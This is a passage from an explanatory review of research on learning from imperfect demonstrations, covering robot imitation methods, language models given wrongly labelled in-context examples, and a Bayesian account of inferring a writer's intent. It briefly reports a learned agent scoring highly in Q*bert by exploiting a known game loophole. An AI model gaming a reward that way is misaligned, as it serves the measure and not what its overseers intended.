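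The simulated robots show a milder version of the problem. The earliest demonstrations for a running robot called HalfCheetah showed it crawling, since it had not yet learned to stand. T-REX learned a faster crawl that covered 47 units of distance, compared with 13 for the best demonstration and 199 for a policy trained on the true reward. T-REX captured the goal of moving forward but kept the crawling. This is a failure only if the demonstrator did not want the robot to crawl, which can't be determined from a ranking of crawls by distance.

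### Making a ranking out of noise

Ranking is tedious, and nobody may be available to do it for old recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum automated it with a procedure called D-REX, which clones the demonstrator's policy and then runs the clone many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the Atari games, it replaced 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the actions in different runs. D-REX ranks the runs from fewest random actions to most and passes the ranking to T-REX. It produces a hundred ranked runs from ten demonstrations of a game or one demonstration for a simulated robot.

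D-REX gets its extra information by assuming that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour, so adding noise to the demonstrator's actions makes the results worse. In air hockey, a noisier arm hits the puck less often, so hits must be good. Anything that stays the same at every noise level, such as the colour of the table, must be irrelevant. The assumption is weak, but it rules out the explanation that the demonstrator wants the opposite of what they seem to want, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply to D-REX.

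D-REX does not separate a systematic error from the goal. Suppose it cloned the pupil who answers 52 − 37 with 25, and then replaced more and more of the clone's digits with random ones. The answer 25 would become rarer as the noise increased, so D-REX would rate 25 as a good answer. A teacher who ranked the pupil's worksheets would not make this mistake.

Brown, Goo and Niekum report that D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In HalfCheetah, for example, the return rose from 188 to 973. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by 9.5 points on average although its demonstrators usually won. D-REX again scored very high in Q∗bert, with 22,544 against 850, by using what the researchers call a known loophole in the game. They also checked whether D-REX was just rewarding survival, since noisy players tend to die early. A player trained with one point for every moment it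 stayed alive did worse than D-REX in every Atari game except Pong.

The same paper gives a condition under which a robot is certain to beat its demonstrators, at least on average:

J_best − J_demo > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

J_best is the highest expected return any policy could achieve under the true reward function, and J_demo is the average return of the demonstrations. The discount factor is γ, and e is the learned reward function's largest error in any situation. The term d measures how far the robot's behaviour is from ideal. It is the largest difference between the robot and an ideal policy in the discounted total of any feature the reward function uses.

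With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. The robot will beat any demonstrators whose average return is more than 2 + d below the best possible. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so a shortfall of 2 is small, and most human demonstrators would fall short by more than that.

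The requirement quickly becomes harder to meet as the reward error grows. An error of 0.1 raises the term to 20, and an error of 0.5 raises it to 100, the most any demonstrator could fall short by. Because e is the error in the worst-judged situation, one bad mistake about a rare situation is enough to remove the guarantee. The behaviour term can also be large. If an ideal policy showed some feature at every step and the robot showed it at every second step, d would be about 50.

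The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a robot may beat its teachers without meeting it. Nobody could check it in a real application, because both sides of the inequality depend on the true reward function. The condition is useful because it shows that, for a given quality of learned reward, poor teachers are easier to beat than good ones, and no robot can be guaranteed to beat a perfect one. Part of the success on Atari is therefore due to how badly the demonstrators played.

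### Knowing who gave each demonstration

A chess website may have no ranking of its games, but it does know who played them. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this kind of record as their only extra information. Their method, ILEED, assumes that all the demonstrators are attempting the same good policy and that each follows it with a different degree of reliability. When there are n possible actions, demonstrator i takes action a in situation s with probability

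P_i(a | s) = ρ × P_good(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / n

where ρ is the demonstrator's expertise, between 0 and 1. Suppose there are four possible moves and one of them is right. A demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 makes the right move 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 92.5% of the time, and one with an expertise of 0.2 makes it 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 40% of the time.

ILEED estimates the good policy and each person's expertise together, by finding the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. Someone whose actions are scattered gets a low expertise estimate and has little influence on the policy. Setting everyone's expertise to 1 turns the method back into behavioural cloning. Expertise can also vary with the situation, so the robot can learn to wash dishes mainly from one person and to vacuum mainly from another. Unlike T-REX and D-REX, ILEED needs no simulator to practise in.

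Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on recordings of six people steering a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Two of the operators were good, two were fair and two were poor. Averaged over seven combinations of these operators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, against 61.6% for the strongest version of behavioural cloning. With all six operators' recordings, however, both methods reached 78.0%. ILEED reached 72.7% with the good operators' recordings alone, so discarding the weaker operators' recordings would have been a mistake, although part of the difference must come from having three times as much data.

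ILEED gained more when the demonstrators had different strengths. In one simulation, three demonstrators were each expert at one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 over the three tasks, and ILEED scored 0.70. When all three were experts at every task, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94, because it was still estimating differences in skill that did not exist.

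Beliaev and colleagues used the chess games to test the expertise estimates themselves. They divided players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED the players' endgames, but not the ratings or the rules of chess. ILEED ranked the five groups in the right order, although its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

ILEED relies on errors being random and individual. If a whole class of pupils had the same subtraction bug, the method would infer that the bug was the good policy and estimate that the pupils were highly expert. Even without a shared bug, behaviour can be ambiguous. Suppose that in some situation everyone goes left three times out of four and right otherwise. The good policy may be to mix the two in that proportion, with everyone following it perfectly, or it may be to go left always, with everyone having an expertise of 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 75%. Beliaev and colleagues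 prove that the method can distinguish these cases if different situations draw on overlapping skills, because an estimate of someone's expertise in one situation must then fit their behaviour in others. The proof assumes that the learner already knows which skills each situation requires.

### Weighting moves and labelling failures

A poor demonstration may contain good moves, so giving it a single rank or its author a single level of expertise loses information. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) presents CAIL, a method that learns a separate weight for every action in every demonstration. It learns these weights from a ranking of a small share of the demonstrations, 5% in the paper's experiments.

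CAIL repeats three steps. It first makes a trial update to the robot's policy and reward function, using the current weights. It then checks how well the resulting reward function reproduces the small ranking, and adjusts the weights to improve the match. Finally, it discards the trial update and makes a real one with the new weights. Actions that lead the robot towards a reward function that contradicts the ranking gradually lose influence.

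Zhang and colleagues compared CAIL with seven other methods on four tasks, two of which required a robot arm, one simulated and one real, to carry a bottle past an obstacle. CAIL had the highest average return on all four. Its lead over the next best method was statistically significant on a simulated reaching task and on the real arm, but not on the simulated arm or a simulated four-legged walker. T-REX did poorly with so few ranked demonstrations, probably because it could not learn a reward function that generalized beyond them.

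D-REX also did poorly because it depends on added noise making a policy worse. Some of the demonstrations, such as those in which the arm hit the obstacle, were worse than random behaviour. Adding noise to a policy that steers into an obstacle can improve it, and D-REX would then rank the runs in the wrong order.

Marking demonstrations as failures can be enough for a robot to do better than its teachers. Brown and colleagues describe two early methods that use such labels. In 2011, Grollman and Billard taught a robot from a person's attempts at a task, all of which had failed. Someone had to label the attempts as failures and sort them into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. Most of the information comes from the sorting, which places the goal somewhere between the two groups. In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues used both successes and failures. Their method looks for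 a policy that matches the successes and differs from the failures on a list of known features.

Without any labels, a learner can assume that the majority of demonstrations are right. Brown and colleagues mention methods that identify bad demonstrations by how much they differ from the rest, but these work only if most of the demonstrations come from experts. This is the usual way to handle slips, and it fails when most people make the same error.

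### Good enough for the teacher

All of these methods try to make the robot score as highly as possible on some measure. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) questions whether teachers want this. It starts from the theory of satisficing, proposed by the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s, which holds that people facing a hard decision look for an option that is acceptable to them instead of the best one. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily, but without crashing, may be content with the landing. The robot then has to behave in a way that the same person would accept.

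The extra information here is a list of costs, meaning things of which the teacher would always prefer less. For the lunar lander these include the distance from the landing pad and the speed at which the craft rotates. Nobody has to say how important each cost is. If the robot does at least as well as the demonstration on every cost, the teacher should accept the result whatever weights they have in mind. For each cost, the method penalises the robot by

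max(0, α × (robot's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

where α is a positive number that sets the margin by which the robot has to win. Suppose α is 1, and the demonstrator landed 3 units from the pad with a rotation of 4. A robot that lands 2 units away with a rotation of 3 has no penalty. One that lands 1 unit away with a rotation of 6 has no penalty for distance but a penalty of 3 for rotation, and it cannot make up for this by landing even closer.

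T-REX has no such protection. In a task where a moving cart must balance a pole, it scored 199, against 200 for the best methods, but it moved sideways much more than the demonstrators had. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues argue that the demonstrator might well reject this policy. They took how often each method matched or beat a demonstration on every cost, and divided it by how often one random demonstration did the same against another. On the pole task, this ratio was 0.04 for T-REX and 2.64 for the main version of the satisficing method. On the other four tasks, it was zero for T-REX and above 1 for the satisficing method.

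The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the method trains on the same costs that the measure uses. It still did not win everywhere. GAIL, an older imitation method, had a ratio of 6.4 with a hopping robot, although it scored zero on two other tasks. With landings demonstrated by human players, the main version of the satisficing method averaged 193, against 173 for the players, while the older methods all had negative scores. But four other versions of the satisficing method also did worse than the players, so the result depends heavily on the details of the method.

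### Robots that train on failures

Robot learning has since moved towards vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produce movements. People usually train these models on successful demonstrations and throw the failures away. This can discard much of the data. For *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) collected 450 demonstrations of people steering a robot to put plugs into sockets, and 218 of them were failures.

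Adding failed demonstrations to the training data can make a robot perform worse. When Park and colleagues trained an existing model, π0, on both failures and successes, with a reward signal to distinguish them, its success rate at inserting plugs fell from 48% to 30%. In their own system, VINE, the controller that moves the arm learns only from successes, while a separate planner learns from both. The planner considers several sequences of steps, estimates the probability that each will reach the goal before something goes irrecoverably wrong, and passes the most promising one to the controller. Including failure data raised VINE's success rate from 50% to 61% at inserting plugs and from 66% to 75% at packing a drawer. Across four simpler tasks, VINE's advantage over π0 was under two percentage points.

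The failures therefore told the robot which plans to avoid, and the successes told it how to move. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, use failures to correct the movements too. Many vision-language-action models generate a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps. Zheng and colleagues train two generators for this, one on successful attempts and one on failed ones. At each step the robot follows the success generator and subtracts a multiple of what the failure generator proposes. The multiple is

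α × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two proposals and α sets the overall strength. Successful and failed attempts to pick up a can both begin by reaching for it, so at first the proposals point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the failure generator has no effect. If the failed attempts then drift to one side, the angle grows and the robot steers away from them.

On a real arm picking up a yellow cube, the same trained model succeeded in 25 of 50 trials with this correction switched off and 46 of 50 with it on. This is a large effect, though on one simple task. In a longer simulated task, placing a can and a banana on a plate, the success rate was 39% for a model trained only on successes and 71% for the full method. A motion planner had repaired some of the failed attempts, and training on the repaired versions without the correction raised the rate to 56%, which accounts for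 about half of the gain.

The failures in this work come from the robot's own attempts. They show what tends to go wrong when this particular robot tries the task, which may be more useful to it than a person's mistakes with a joystick. Someone still has to label each attempt as a success or failure, and they must already know what the task is to do so. A label for the outcome also doesn't record how the robot did the task, such as whether it held an object by its handle.

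Another approach is to train one model on all the data, with each piece labelled by quality. The company Physical Intelligence did this in *π∗0.6* (2025). The researchers trained a second network to estimate how well an attempt was going, and used its estimates to mark actions as better or worse than expected. The robot model receives this mark as part of its input, so it can learn from poor actions without confusing them with good ones, and a user can then prompt it for good actions.

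The company's later model, *π0.7* (2026), is trained heavily on failed attempts, successes with many mistakes in them, and recordings of earlier models under evaluation. The model reads a description of each episode in its prompt. The researchers report that it sometimes outperforms specialist models trained with reinforcement learning for a single task. They attribute this partly to the poor data, because it shows the robot a wider range of situations than clean demonstrations do. This seems to conflict with what happened when Park and colleagues added failures to π0's training data. The difference may be due to the quality of the labels or to the amount of data, since Park and colleagues had a few hundred demonstrations of each task.

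*ALIGN* (2026) notes that the newer models still leave open how to select or mark individual segments of a mixed recording. A long attempt that ends in failure may contain only one bad movement, and a label on the whole attempt does not identify it. One way to find it is to compare attempts that differ in little else. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs of successful and failed attempts to train a network to predict the consequences of a robot's actions. A network trained mainly on expert demonstrations may be unable to distinguish a firm grip from one that is about to slip, because the two look almost the same on camera. The network learns the difference from the matched pairs, and its predictions then serve as a reward for training the policy.

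## What do language models learn from examples with wrong labels?

The robots that outperformed their teachers had information that distinguished good attempts from bad ones, such as a ranking or a record of which attempts failed. The examples in a prompt usually come without this information. In 2022 and 2023, several groups of researchers deliberately put wrong answers into prompts to test how much language models rely on the answers they are given.

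Nearly all of this work concerns classification, in which a model assigns each input a *label* from a small set of categories. For instance, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative". An example with a wrong label might pair a glowing review with "negative".

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared prompts containing 16 correctly labelled examples, 16 randomly labelled examples, or no examples. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 16 classification datasets and ten multiple-choice ones. (They count twelve models because they got answers from each in two ways.) They tested the two largest models on only six of the 26 datasets.

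Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by zero to five percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Correctly labelled examples generally raised scores considerably compared with no examples, and randomly labelled examples gave most of the same improvement.

With two labels to choose from, about half of random labels will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. This lowered the classification score of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, by nearly ten points. In multiple choice, though, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of having examples.

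Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model chose its answer in the usual way. If the examples contained only inputs or only labels, models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. The examples seem to have shown what kind of text the task involved and which answers were allowed, while the models could already recognise a favourable review.

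Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the pairing of inputs and labels, then language models "do not learn new tasks at test time".

### What the averages hid

A reply, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), appeared within months. It reports results separately for each of 17 classification datasets, and they vary widely. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

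To measure the effect, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct)

The slope β₁ is the model's sensitivity to wrong labels. It averaged up to 0.309 across the datasets, and at that slope, making half the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. For single datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. Most of the least sensitive tasks were ones the models could hardly do. A model performing near chance has little accuracy to lose, so including such tasks in an average makes labels look unimportant.

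The effect of wrong labels also depended on how the answer was computed. A model can estimate the probability of each label given the review, or of the review given each label. Wrong labels matter less with the second method, called the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for their main comparison of three models.

A small drop can also be a large share of what the examples contributed. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* measures this share with a ratio:

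(correct − random) / (correct − none)

The three terms to compare are a model's accuracy with correct labels, with random labels and with no examples. Suppose a model scores 70% with no examples, 76% with correctly labelled examples and 73% with randomly labelled ones. The random labels lower accuracy by only three points, but that is half of the six-point gain from correctly labelled examples.

If one label is much more common than the other, changing labels at random also changes how often each appears. That change alone could explain some of the sensitivity. The researchers checked this by balancing the labels in the imbalanced datasets. Average sensitivity was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights.

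### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explained much of the disagreement by separating two abilities. *Task recognition* means using the examples only to identify a task the model already knows. A model with this ability alone satisfies

p(y | x_test, {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)}) = p(y | x_test, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

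Here y is the model's label for a new input x_test, and the prompt contains K examples. On the left, the model gets the examples as input-label pairs. On the right, it gets the inputs and labels separately. If the equation holds, the model gives the same answer in both cases, so it ignores which label goes with which input. In *task learning*, the model learns a new mapping from the pairs, so the equation fails and wrongly paired labels make its answers worse.

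Pan and colleagues used three kinds of prompt to tell the abilities apart.

| Condition | Labels on film reviews | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | "Positive" and "negative", used correctly | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "Positive" and "negative", assigned at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Symbols such as 0 and 1, used consistently | Learning only |

The abstract prompts did not describe the task. Models associate even a symbol like "0" with negative reviews, so the researchers drew a new pairing of symbols and categories for every test item. They ran all three conditions on 16 classification datasets, covering sentiment, toxic language, topics and the relations between sentences. They tested models from the GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) families.

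With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about ten points given eight examples, and recognition improved little with larger models or more examples. With abstract labels, small models did about equally badly however many examples they had, while large models improved with each increase. Given 32 examples, the largest models did better with abstract symbols than with real words assigned at random. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their own correct-label scores with only 16 abstract-label examples, though the largest LLaMA model did not.

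These results explain why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. Most of their models had 13 billion weights or fewer and were given 16 examples, so they did little task learning. Larger models score higher than smaller ones when the labels are correct, but not when they are random.

The models learned less from abstract labels on harder tasks. Scores rose steeply for sentiment but more slowly for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

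Pan and colleagues admit that success with abstract labels might be an advanced form of recognition. A model could recognise that the prompt sorts reviews by tone, and learn only that 1 stands for "positive". Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, devised a task that depends much less on recognition. Two of them supplied private messages they had sent each other, and the model had to say who wrote each one. Training might have taught the model how to tell writers apart in general, but its training data could not have included these messages. Nearly all the models did better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

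Task recognition and task learning also seem to depend on different parts of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that disabling one set of components destroys recognition, while disabling another mainly lowers accuracy.

### Reversed labels

Random labels contain no rule to learn, but reversing every label creates a consistent rule that contradicts the labels' usual meanings. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used reversed labels to make the examples conflict with the models' prior knowledge. They gave 16 examples per category and reversed a growing share of the labels. They still scored the answers by the usual meanings, so a model that followed fully reversed examples would score below 50%.

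The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, meaning it gave the reversed label more than three times out of four. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Smaller models changed much less, and no model in the original GPT-3 family, including the one with 175 billion weights, scored clearly below random guessing. Pan and colleagues found that the 175-billion-weight model learned abstract labels well, so learning what a neutral symbol stands for is evidently easier than learning to use "negative" for praise.

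Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost very little accuracy and small ones lost a lot, which agrees with the results for abstract labels.

Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points, so the tuning had improved its ability to learn from pairs of inputs and labels. But when the labels were reversed, no Flan-PaLM model scored below random guessing. Instruction tuning normally uses labels in their ordinary sense, and it seems to have strengthened the models' reliance on those meanings even more than their ability to learn new ones.

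This may not be true of instruction tuning in general. Text-davinci-002, the model that fell to 22.5%, belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues left it out of the comparison because they could not tell how else it differed from GPT-3.

### Do the usual meanings ever lose their hold?

Accuracy depends only on which label the model rates most probable, so it can miss a change in the model's confidence. Kossen and colleagues also measured the label probabilities. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt.

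Random labels almost always did harm by this measure when the model could do the task. The largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion weights, did worse on all nine datasets. On film reviews, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label fell by 0.51. This is equivalent to a drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.54, which would not affect accuracy because the right label would still be the most likely. The harm also grew with the number of examples, so a test with 16 examples understates it.

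When the labels were reversed, the models usually learned to follow the examples, even some small models that Wei and colleagues would have expected to ignore them. But they remained much less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap in certainty stopped shrinking before the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped only at first. Neutral labels such as A and B were harder to learn than ordinary labels but easier than reversed ones. Kossen and colleagues concluded that what a model learns in training has a lasting effect that examples cannot overcome.

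That conclusion extrapolates beyond the number of examples that fit in the prompt, and reversed labels may explain less of the levelling off than they appear to. Adding examples to a prompt can stop helping even when they are all correct. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested a model with 27 billion weights on 23 difficult tasks. The model scored 64.6% with 30 examples available for its prompts and 64.2% with about 150. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised its score from 62.6% to 72.6%.

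Kossen and colleagues also switched from ordinary to reversed labels halfway through a prompt, or the other way round. After equal numbers of examples of each kind, the models favoured the more recent rule. A wrong label near the end of a prompt therefore probably does more harm than one near the beginning.

### Ignoring an error or seeing past it

A model that answers correctly after reading random labels may have noticed the mistakes and worked out what the writer meant, or it may not have used the labels. The answer 21 in the addition prompt was ambiguous in the same way.

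The table shows what three idealised learners would do with labelled film reviews. One ignores which label goes with which review, one copies the pairing, and one uses the pairing but discounts occasional errors.

| Labels in the examples | Ignores the pairing | Copies the pairing | Discounts occasional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few wrong, with no pattern | Usual meaning | Usual meaning, with some errors | Usual meaning |
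| Random | Usual meaning | Guesses | Usual meaning, once it gives up on the labels |
| All reversed | Usual meaning | Reversed meaning | Either, depending on what it takes the writer to want |
| Abstract symbols | Guesses | Right symbol | Right symbol |

Testing a model with abstract labels, unlike random ones, can show whether it ignores the pairing between inputs and labels or discounts errors. Small models did so badly with abstract labels in later experiments that most of the small models Min and colleagues tested probably ignored the pairing. If so, their tolerance of wrong labels is no evidence that they could infer anyone's intent.

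Showing that a model recognises and disregards wrong labels would require evidence that it can learn from how inputs are paired with labels, and that it keeps to the intended task when a few pairs are wrong. Even this would leave some doubt, because strong prior knowledge could outweigh a few bad examples without the model treating them as errors. Kossen and colleagues found that models became less confident in their answers when labels were random, which would not happen if they ignored the pairing completely. The researchers also suggest that a capable model might recognise random labels as random and imitate the randomness.

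There is also no agreed right answer when labels are reversed. When a task has two labels, making every label wrong and reversing every label produce the same prompt. Min and colleagues counted it as a success when a model kept to the usual meanings after reading such a prompt, while Wei and colleagues counted the opposite response as evidence of an ability. Either response can be right, depending on whether the writer mixed up two columns in a spreadsheet or is using "positive" in an unusual sense, as doctors do when a positive test is bad news.

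### Newer and smaller models

These experiments are dated, since they used models from 2023 or earlier. Later replications confirm that labels matter but suggest that model size matters less than the earlier results indicated.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the random-label test on seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, using 16 of the original study's datasets. Unlike Min and colleagues, they found that every model's score varied with the share of correct labels. Adding examples made the models worse when a quarter of the labels or fewer were correct, and helped five of the seven when three quarters were correct. A learner that discounts occasional errors would behave this way, but so would one that follows the majority.

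Wang and colleagues also tested the seven models with consistently reversed labels, scoring them on how well they followed the reversal. All seven did better with examples than without. This improvement is easy to achieve, because a model with no examples will apply the labels' usual meanings and score badly. Still, the models did respond to reversed labels, whereas Wei and colleagues had seen little response in models of that size.

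*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and reached the opposite conclusion, that small models cannot learn reversed labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. However, this rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model, however well it followed the examples.

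Krishna Kumar's other figures are more informative. With no examples, an instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion weights labelled 90% of the film reviews in one dataset correctly. After eight reversed examples, it gave the reversed label 53% of the time. The effect was much larger with eight examples than with one, and nobody tried more than eight. The prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which contradicts reversed examples if "positive" has its usual meaning. So the model had conflicting evidence about what the writer wanted when it gave these mixed answers.

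Social scientists use written definitions to sort texts into categories. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped these definitions so that each belonged to a different label. Given news reports of protests and no examples, a Mistral model with seven billion weights followed the swapped definitions for 11% of the reports and kept to the original categories for 56%. Examples had more influence. Changing only their labels redirected the models' answers, and supplying the correct definitions weakened this effect but did not remove it. Written instructions therefore do not reliably protect against mislabelled examples, at least for the open models in this study, which had up to 70 billion weights.

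Models that process images can sometimes override their training more completely than Kossen and colleagues' results suggest. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used pictures that contradict what the models learned. After 16 examples, the probability of the correct answer to questions about colour came close to 1, while answers about ordinary pictures hardly changed. This test was easier than reversed labels in one respect, because the examples agreed with the pictures. A model had to use the picture instead of relying on memory, but it did not have to call anything by the wrong name.

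Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, might notice when the examples conflict with the task. The closest evidence is a translation experiment in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026). The prompt gives a word an unusual meaning, and one version also includes an instruction to ignore that meaning. With this instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly used the supplied meaning in 29% of trials without reasoning and in none with reasoning. With reasoning, it still used the supplied meaning almost every time in the other versions.

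Reasoning made GPT-5.5 better at distinguishing when to follow the prompt, but it made two Qwen3 models use the supplied meaning almost regardless of the instructions. With reasoning, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from using that meaning in 57% of all trials to using it in 99%. A fifth of the trials included an instruction not to use it, so the model must have used it anyway in more than nine out of ten of those. These prompts stated the meaning outright, and a model might treat a meaning it has to infer from examples differently.

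### Does scale turn models into copiers?

In 2022 and 2023, larger models reacted more to wrong labels than smaller ones did, which suggests that more advanced models could cope worse with flawed examples. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers the theoretical explanation that small models focus on the most important features of the input, while large ones cover more features and are more easily distracted by noise.

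Model size only partly explains how models respond to wrong labels. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, sensitivity to wrong labels levelled off at about six billion parameters, although accuracy with correct labels kept rising up to 175 billion. PaLM and Flan-PaLM come in the same sizes but responded differently to reversed labels, so training also matters.

By contrast, for *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), researchers put the test item itself into the prompt with a label, so that a model only had to copy the label to succeed. Models copied random labels less reliably than labels from human annotators. The difference tended to be larger in the more capable model families, and usually in the larger models within each family, and these models were less likely than weaker ones to copy an implausible label. The researchers attributed this to the stronger influence of prior knowledge.

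In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the ability to use the pairing of inputs and labels grew with scale. A model needs this ability both to copy an error and to follow a writer who wants something unusual, such as the extra one in the fence-post sums. How a model uses it depends partly on how consistent the examples are and how much probability the model assigns to the usual task before seeing them. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning describe this trade-off.

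### Beyond classification

A label is a single word or symbol, so it is either right or wrong. Most examples that people write for language models are longer. A worked solution can use the right method but contain one bad step. A model could learn from the solution's layout and reasoning, and either repeat the mistake or avoid it. Kossen and colleagues add that labels may matter less in question answering, because the answer to one question often reveals little about the answer to the next.

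Correct examples can also lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of examples and gave each altered input its correct answer. Accuracy could still fall substantially in sentiment classification, logical reasoning and mathematical word problems, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

There is some early evidence on errors in longer examples. Min and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh altered the written reasoning in worked solutions. Substituting reasoning from a different problem made models perform much worse, but inserting wrong equations did less damage than one might expect.

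## How many flawed examples should change a learner's mind about the task?

The writer of "12, 7 gives 20" may want ordinary sums and have slipped, or may want the total plus one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says how far each example should shift the odds between the two:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the example under one task ÷ its probability under the other)

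For two tasks A and B and examples e₁ to eₙ, this becomes

P(A | e₁, …, eₙ) / P(B | e₁, …, eₙ) = P(A) / P(B) × P(e₁ | A) / P(e₁ | B) × … × P(eₙ | A) / P(eₙ | B)

The vertical bar means "given". P(A) is the *prior* of task A, the probability the learner assigns to A before seeing any examples. The formula assumes that, for a given task, one example does not affect the next.

Suppose the learner starts with odds of 1 to 99 for the odd rule, "add, then add one", against ordinary addition, and that writers put down the answer they intend 95% of the time and any particular near miss, such as one too high, 1% of the time. An answer that is one too high is then 95 times likelier under the odd rule than under ordinary addition, and the reverse is true of a correct sum.

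| Answers in the prompt | Odds for the odd rule | Probability of the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One too high | 95 to 99 | 49% |
| Two too high | 9,025 to 99 | 99% |
| One too high, one correct | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One too high, three correct | 1 to 893,475 | About one in 900,000 |
| Four too high | 81,450,625 to 99 | 99.9999% |

The last two rows match the two addition prompts with four completed lines. If these are the only two possible tasks, a reader should reply 21 to the prompt with one wrong answer and 22 to the prompt with four wrong answers.

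The learner's prior matters less here than how careless it assumes the writer to be. Even if the learner initially gave the odd rule a one-in-a-million chance, three answers that were one too high would raise that to 46%, and a fourth would raise it to 99%. But if the learner assumes the writer gives the intended answer 60% of the time and goes one too high 20% of the time, each such answer favours the odd rule by a ratio of only 3, instead of 95. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, it would take five of them to make the odd rule more likely than not.

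Because each correct sum cancels one wrong one, six high answers and four correct ones give the same 99% confidence as two high answers alone. That seems overconfident, and it happens because Bayes' rule compares only the explanations on the list. A writer who misses the intended answer 5% of the time would almost never produce such a mixture under either rule. A learner who also considered that the writer might be guessing would soon favour that explanation.

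### A writer who always errs upward

The list also leaves out a writer who means ordinary addition but always counts one too many. Apart from the occasional slip, this writer's answers are one too high, as they would be under the odd rule. Each example is therefore equally probable under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing more examples doesn't change their relative odds.

Suppose the learner thinks this biased writer is twice as likely as a writer who wants the extra one. The three explanations then start with weights of 99, 1 and 2.

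| Answers one too high | Ordinary addition with slips | Odd rule | Addition by a biased writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 25.8% | 24.7% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 33.2% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The examples quickly rule out occasional slips, but the biased writer remains twice as likely as the odd rule however many examples follow. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal. With these weights, the learner should answer 21, because there is a two-thirds probability that the writer wants a correct sum. If the two weights were swapped, it should answer 22.

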